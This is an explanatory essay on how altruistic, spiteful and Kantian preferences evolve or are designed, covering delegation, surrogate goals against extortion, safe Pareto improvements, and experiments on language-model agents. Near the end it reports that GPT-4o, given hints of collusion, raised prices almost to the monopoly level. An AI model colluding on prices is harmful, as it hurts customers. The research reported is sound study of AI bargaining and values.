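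Oppression often requires sacrifices from the oppressors, which selfish people would leave to each other. Suppose a ruling group has ten members, and each can help enforce a tax on outsiders. A member who helps gives up 1, provides 0.5 to every member including himself, and takes 8 from the outsiders. A selfish member would lose 0.5 by helping, so he doesn't, and the tax fails. A member helps if he gives each other member's payoff a weight above 1/9 relative to his own. If all ten help, each gains 4 and the outsiders lose 80. A member who gives the others a weight of 0.5 would refuse only if he also gave the outsiders a weight of at least about 0.22.

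Chiu and Zhong apply their bargaining model to a society with white and black capitalists and workers, and ask who gains when whites grow more attached to each other and blacks respond in the same way. If there are hardly any black capitalists, white capitalists get more money as long as white workers are not too numerous (less than 52.5% of the population when white capitalists are 5%). White workers also gain if there are fewer capitalists than white workers. They prefer an alliance with white capitalists to one with black workers if there are also fewer capitalists than black workers. Since total output stays the same, black workers lose what whites gain.

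Chiu and Zhong compare this result with South Africa, where whites were about 21% of the population in 1951 and the government enforced racial segregation. In Singapore, where about 77% of people were ethnic Chinese in 1970, the government limited the use of the Chinese language, as the model would predict for a ruling class from a large majority. Two countries are too few to test the theory, and it assumes that each group bargains as a unit. But the theory gives one reason why poor members of a ruling race might support racial loyalty even if no one has deceived them.

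## How preferences are selected, delegated or designed

Chiu and Zhong's loyal groups get more money because the other group can see their loyalty and expects them to walk away from a bad deal. If the loyalty were hidden, the other group would offer no more than before, and loyalty would only lead members to reject some profitable deals. Other kinds of concern likewise change only the agent's own behavior unless others can see them and so treat the agent differently.

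### Concern that others can see

Economists often use a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992 to study which preferences survive. Selection depends on material payoffs, as in Alger and Weibull's model, so a preference spreads if the people who have it end up richer than average, even if they don't care about money.

In 1998 Helmut Bester and Güth used this method to ask whether altruism can survive. Two partners choose how much effort to make, x and y, and the first partner's material payoff is

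π = x·(m + k·y − x)

The second partner's payoff is the same with x and y swapped. If k is positive, each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. The table shows some results for m = 6 and k = 0.8, where the altruists have α = 2/3:

| First partner, second partner | Efforts | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 5, 5 | 25, 25 |
| Visible altruist, selfish | 6.8, 5.7 | 25.7, 32.8 |
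| Hidden altruist, selfish | 6.3, 5 | 23.2, 30.3 |
| Visible altruist, visible altruist | 9, 9 | 37.8, 37.8 |

A selfish partner who can see that the other is an altruist expects her to work hard. Her effort makes his more productive, so he works harder too, and she gains more from this than she loses by working harder for his sake. He gains even more than she does, but selfish people rarely meet an altruist when altruists are few. Most of them therefore earn 25, while the altruists earn 25.7, so altruism spreads. Once nearly everyone is an altruist, a selfish newcomer earns 32.8 while the rest earn 37.8. The stable weight on a partner's payoff in this model is k/(2 − k), which is 2/3 here.

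Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to spite and showed that if one person's effort makes the other's less productive, k is negative and so is the stable weight. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their combined output. Selfish firms earn 16 each. A firm known to have α = −1/3 earns 17.3, because its rival expects it to produce more and cuts its own output. The rival's profit falls to 13. If both firms are spiteful, each earns 13.5.

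Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2007 that such results are typical. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, some departure from selfishness raises a player's own payoff if others can see it, so selection does not lead to pure selfishness. The departure may be kind or spiteful, depending on the game.

In the donation game, by contrast, a selfish player defects whatever he believes about the other player, so a visible altruist with α = 0.5 still loses 1 to him. Visible preferences help the altruist in this game only if others adjust their behaviour to them. Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, mention a model by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan in which "reciprocators" are altruistic towards each other but spiteful towards selfish people. Reciprocators would earn 2 from each other in the donation game and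 nothing from selfish players, who would earn nothing from anyone. Reciprocators can therefore invade a selfish population.

### When preferences are hidden

The hidden altruist in the effort model earns 23.2 instead of 25, because she works harder and her partner doesn't respond. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 2001 that selfish preferences generally win when preferences are hidden and members of a large population meet at random. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied a wide range of preferences, both visible and hidden. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must give players the most they can get if they all act alike. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium for people who care only about their material payoffs, which in the donation game is mutual defection.

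Dividing a population into groups doesn't necessarily help cooperators. Bergstrom's *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002) discusses a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith in which two mice, each timid or aggressive, settle in each haystack, breed all summer and scatter at harvest. Suppose two aggressive mice leave 8 descendants between them, while an aggressive mouse paired with a timid one leaves 8 and the timid one leaves none. If two timid mice leave 12, or 6 each, the founders are in a prisoner's dilemma and aggression wins. If two timid mice leave 24, or 12 each, a timid mouse with a timid companion leaves more descendants than the 8 an aggressive mouse would leave in its place. The game is then a stag hunt, and timidity spreads once more than half the mice are timid.

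Bergstrom proves that when such groups form at random and the founders face a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable population consists entirely of defectors. Cooperation can survive only if the founders play a different game or if individuals of the same type meet more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a fraction σ of people's meetings are with their own kind and the rest are random. In the donation game, cooperators earn σ·b − c more than defectors, however common they are. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.5 more at σ = 0.5 and 0.25 less at σ = 0.25. The two earn the same at σ = 1/3, which is also the threshold for the Kantian weight κ in the one-shot game. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull prove a general version of this result, which is that when preferences are hidden, the stable κ equals the degree of assortment, σ.

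Coordination games show why selection favours Kantians over altruists here. In the earlier example, where the good norm was worth 2 and the bad one 1, Kantians abandoned the bad norm if κ was above 1/2, while altruists stayed with it. Newcomers who follow the good norm meet each other in a fraction σ of their meetings and earn 2σ on average, so they do better than everyone else if σ is above 1/2. A Kantian with κ = σ therefore switches exactly when people like her would gain by it. Altruists keep the bad norm even then, so newcomers could outcompete them.

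Siblings often share inherited traits, so σ between them is about 1/2 for a rare new trait, but Alger and Weibull's 2009 paper finds that the stable degree of altruism between siblings is lower than that. In its model, each sibling works to improve their chance of a good harvest, and one who has a good harvest can share it with one who doesn't. A less altruistic sibling works less, because they care less about being able to help, and benefits from the other's generosity. This puts generous siblings at a disadvantage and keeps the stable degree of altruism below 1/2. It falls further in harsh environments, where people work harder and so gain more by slacking off. Both siblings would still be best off if each cared about the other as much as about themselves.

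### Emotions as signals

Most people's preferences are partly visible. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions reveal them. Someone who blushes when she lies is a safer business partner than someone who doesn't, and it is riskier to cheat someone who flies into a rage. Such signals work only if selfish people find them hard to fake.

If faking is possible, honest people have to check whom they are dealing with. Suppose a fraction q of a population is honest and wants to cooperate with other honest people, while the rest are imitators who look honest but always defect. Before playing the standard donation game, an honest person can find out which kind she has met, which lowers her payoff by 0.2. If she checks and defects against imitators, she averages 2q − 0.2. If she trusts everyone without checking, she averages 3q − 1, so checking is better when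 q is below 0.8.

When the share of honest people, q, is between 0.1 and 0.8, honest people check, imitators earn nothing, and honesty spreads. When q is above 0.8, nobody checks and imitators do better than honest people. The population therefore settles at 80% honest people, about 42% of whom check. Imitators never disappear, because honest people stop checking when imitators become rare.

Frank tested part of this idea in an experiment with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993). Small groups of strangers talked for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and they predicted better than chance who would defect. Their predictions were far from perfect, as one would expect if imitators survive. They may have relied on what others promised, so the experiment doesn't show that they were reading emotions.

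### Visible and hidden refusers

Visibility also determines whom a refusal protects. In the ransom example, an attack costs the extorter 2, a target who pays loses 6 and one who refuses loses 10. The next table shows what happens to a hundred targets when the extorter can or can't tell who would refuse:

| Refusers | Can the extorter tell? | Whom it attacks | Loss to each refuser | Loss to each payer | Total loss |
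|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Everyone | 10 | 6 | 840 |
| 60 | Yes | The 40 payers | 0 | 6 | 240 |
| 70 | No | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Yes | The 30 payers | 0 | 6 | 180 |

Visible refusers escape attack even when they are rare, so selection favours them from the start. Hidden refusers can protect everyone, but selection works against them until they make up two thirds of targets, because below that share they lose more than payers do.

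Visible refusal may also harm the people who still pay. If a gang has time to attack only 30 of 100 targets a year and all of them would pay, each has a 30% chance of being attacked. If 60 become known refusers, the gang makes the same 30 attacks on the other 40, whose chance rises to 75%. The number of attacks falls only when there are more than 70 known refusers, because fewer than 30 payers are then left to attack. An altruist who refuses for the sake of other victims may therefore do them more good by keeping her intention secret, provided that many others will also refuse.

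Research on car theft provides some evidence for this. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police trace a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, and theft fell sharply in cities where the device became available. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the people who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit. A visible lock on the steering wheel protects its owner, but it may send the thief to the next car.

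People who love a potential hostage should usually hide it from kidnappers, who would otherwise know whom to take. Selection would therefore favour hidden affection over visible affection here, although hidden affection brings none of the advantages that altruists had in the effort model.

### Sending someone else to bargain

People can't easily choose their own preferences, but they can choose who acts for them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent with different aims. An extortionist, for example, may employ thugs because victims believe they will do things that he might be unwilling to do himself.

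Suppose two owners are dividing one unit of money, and each may send an agent who wants money for the owner but dislikes the other side so much that any deal feels like a loss of 0.6. By Nash's solution, a hostile agent who faces an ordinary one gets 0.8, as a bargainer would who counted the deal as a harm of 0.6. The owner doesn't share the agent's dislike, so for the owner the extra 0.3 is pure gain. But two hostile agents would each need more than 0.6, so they can't agree:

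| | Other sends ordinary agent | Other sends hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner sends ordinary agent** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| **Owner sends hostile agent** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

An owner does better by sending a hostile agent if the other owner is less than 60% likely to send one. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each sends a hostile agent 60% of the time, 36% of negotiations fail, and each owner's average payoff is only 0.32.

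Even without a breakdown, owners can end up worse off when both delegate. If the shareholders of one firm in the earlier example hire a manager with α = −1/3 towards its rival, their profit rises from 16 to 17.3. The rival's shareholders can then raise their own profit from 13 to 13.5 by hiring a spiteful manager too. The shareholders are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms end up with 13.5 instead of 16.

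Delegation works only if the other side can see the agent's aims and believes the person who appointed the agent won't interfere. For example, a lawyer known for never settling gains nothing for her client if the other side knows that the client keeps giving her new instructions.

A family can use the same method to reduce its exposure to a kidnapper. Suppose a hostage stands to lose 20 and his father, who has α = 1, would pay up to 20. If the father irrevocably gives control of the money to an uncle with α = 0.25, the family will pay at most 5. A kidnapper who knows this will demand less, or may not take a hostage at all. One who doesn't know may demand 15 and harm the hostage when the uncle refuses.

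### Surrogate goals

Someone who designs an artificial agent can choose its aims directly. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra aim that the designer adds to an agent so that extorters will threaten that aim instead of something people value. The Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

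In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Extorters can now threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill her. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

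A more practical example comes from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes his decisions, and he can instruct it to treat a threat to burn $100 just as seriously. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200, that the advertisements would cost him $500, and that his agent gives in 90% of the time:

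| Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average spending |
|---|---|---|
| To run the advertisements | 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 500 = $230 | $10 |
| To burn the money | 0.9 × 200 = $180 | $10 |

Alice is as likely to get her way as before and spends the same amount. Bob avoids the harm from the threats she carries out, but he still loses whatever his agent concedes.

Baumann sets several conditions for this to work. First, the surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's other aims when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of that size don't occur in nature, so Alice can otherwise live as before. Second, the extorter shouldn't be able to threaten both goals with one act, as he could if the surrogate goal were to prevent murders. He might still threaten both separately to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests making Alice's dislike grow with the size of the sphere. The extorter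 can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead.

Third, extorters must believe that the agent has the new goal. But once Alice cares about spheres, she has every reason to keep it secret, so she should announce the change before making it. An artificial agent could have the goal from the start, and other parties might be able to inspect or simulate the agent.

Fourth, the surrogate goal should leave extortion about as profitable as before. Alice attracts more extortion if it becomes more profitable. If it becomes less profitable, extorters may punish her for changing her values, and they would aim that punishment at her original goals. A policy of never paying also carries this risk of punishment.

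The fourth condition is hard to meet because extorters differ. Baumann names private information as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Suppose making spheres is easier than killing for one extorter but harder for another. The second will still threaten Alice's life. She could get him to threaten to make spheres instead by giving in to sphere threats more readily, but this would also make extorting her more profitable for the first.

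If Alice's relatives also want her to live but care nothing about spheres, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a sphere threat affects only her. An extorter may then prefer the death threat. Baumann suggests that everyone should choose surrogate goals that overlap as much as their original ones do, but admits that this would be hard to coordinate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that such an agent would not be content with its own values. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has the same reason for protecting them that she once had for protecting her life. She might add a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, or remove her concern for spheres. Baumann replies that she could also care about keeping her new values. Alternatively, she could keep her original values and follow the best overall policy for them, taking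 sphere threats seriously if that policy requires it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) introduced in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the players would otherwise have behaved, so they don't need to agree on what would have happened.

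The owners who each considered sending a hostile agent show why this matters. They could agree to split the money evenly, but an owner who expects to get 0.8 would refuse. Even one who doesn't expect it has a reason to claim she does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example of how two players can improve such a game without settling this question. Each can Dare or Swerve, and they agree to replace the original payoffs with the new ones:

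| First player, second player | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' reasons for choosing each action don't change. In either game, a player should Dare if she thinks the other will Dare with probability below 1/6. An optimist who expects to get 5 will still get 5, and the player who swerves will get 3 instead of 1.

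The better payoffs come from the second player conceding, which he would never choose alone because it gives the first player 8 and him nothing. The players first bind themselves to act according to what they write on paper, where "Dare" and "Swerve" are only tokens. If the first writes Dare and the second writes Swerve, the second concedes and the first pays him 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write Dare, they both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each an average of −2.

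Because players can't always find a suitable way to reach the new payoffs, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let them destroy some of their own gains, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. With such contracts, a safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, payments between players made improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods had.

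The method is limited because it requires binding agreements and assumes that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. A player who writes Dare to look fearsome to future opponents may behave differently if they know they would lose only 2 in a clash. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) consider players who act through computer programs that respond to each other. These programs "renegotiate" by replacing the outcome of the default programs, if it would be wasteful, with one that is better for both players. This makes commitments easier for software than for people.

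### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the alternative version of that scenario, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model passes if it gives in to both threats equally often.

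Simply explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One was fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired responses. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model first decided whether someone was threatening to burn money, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Of the two, fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats slightly better.

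The three-step method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. In 1,216 scenarios where someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. These changes are undesirable because a surrogate goal should matter only under threat. A model with a general goal of preventing money from burning might waste Bob's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

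These results show that a designer can make a model treat two threats alike, at least in short written scenarios with two possible answers. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The models often gave in even to pointless threats until the researchers told them not to. The experiments also included no extorters who could choose what to threaten, so we still don't know whether real extorters would switch to threatening to burn money.

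### Training models to care about others

Researchers have also trained language models to give weight to other players' payoffs or to moral rules. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2, a small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward, and compared several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to α = 1. A rule-based reward penalised the model for defecting against someone who had just cooperated.

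Models learned the moral strategies, and a model first trained to be selfish could unlearn its selfishness when the training switched to a moral reward. Some of what the models learned carried over to four other two-player, two-action games.

The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent had done, so a player who always defected could exploit it in every round, as they could any strong altruist. This behaviour fits the values its designers gave it, but if the model is spending its owner's money, the owner will probably object. The rule against betraying cooperators is safer because it doesn't penalise defecting against a defector, much as a concern for fairness protected some of the learners in repeated play.

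*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but also made them easier for selfish agents to exploit. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues tested transfer on games too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general moral outlook.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested transfer to less similar problems. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 examples of reasoning and choices in economic games. They trained one version to maximise its own payoff and another to follow the Kantian formula with κ = 0.5. The original model tended to cooperate too much and respond weakly to changes in payoffs. Both fine-tuned versions followed their intended preferences more consistently.

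The researchers then asked the models about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people. Both fine-tuned versions approved of saving more lives. The selfish version was less willing to buy such a car when the buyer's family would be riding in it, while the Kantian version answered the same regardless of the passengers.

In a second test, the models set prices for two competing firms over many rounds. With instructions that encouraged competition, the selfish version chose the equilibrium price for selfish firms, and the Kantian version priced well below it. With instructions that hinted at collusion, all the models charged more than that equilibrium price, but the Kantian version raised its price least, and the original GPT-4o raised its price almost to the monopoly level.

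The fine-tuned model's lower prices are good for customers, but the Kantian formula predicts higher ones. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 12 − 2p + p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. Selfish firms charge 4, and the price that maximises their joint profit is 6. A Kantian firm also considers what it would earn if both charged the same price, so with κ = 0.5 it charges 4.8. The formula gives no weight to customers, because they aren't players in the game. Either the model had learned a broader idea of fairness than the formula contains, or it had failed to apply the formula to a new problem. Either way, its behaviour in the training games was a poor guide to whose interests it would count elsewhere.
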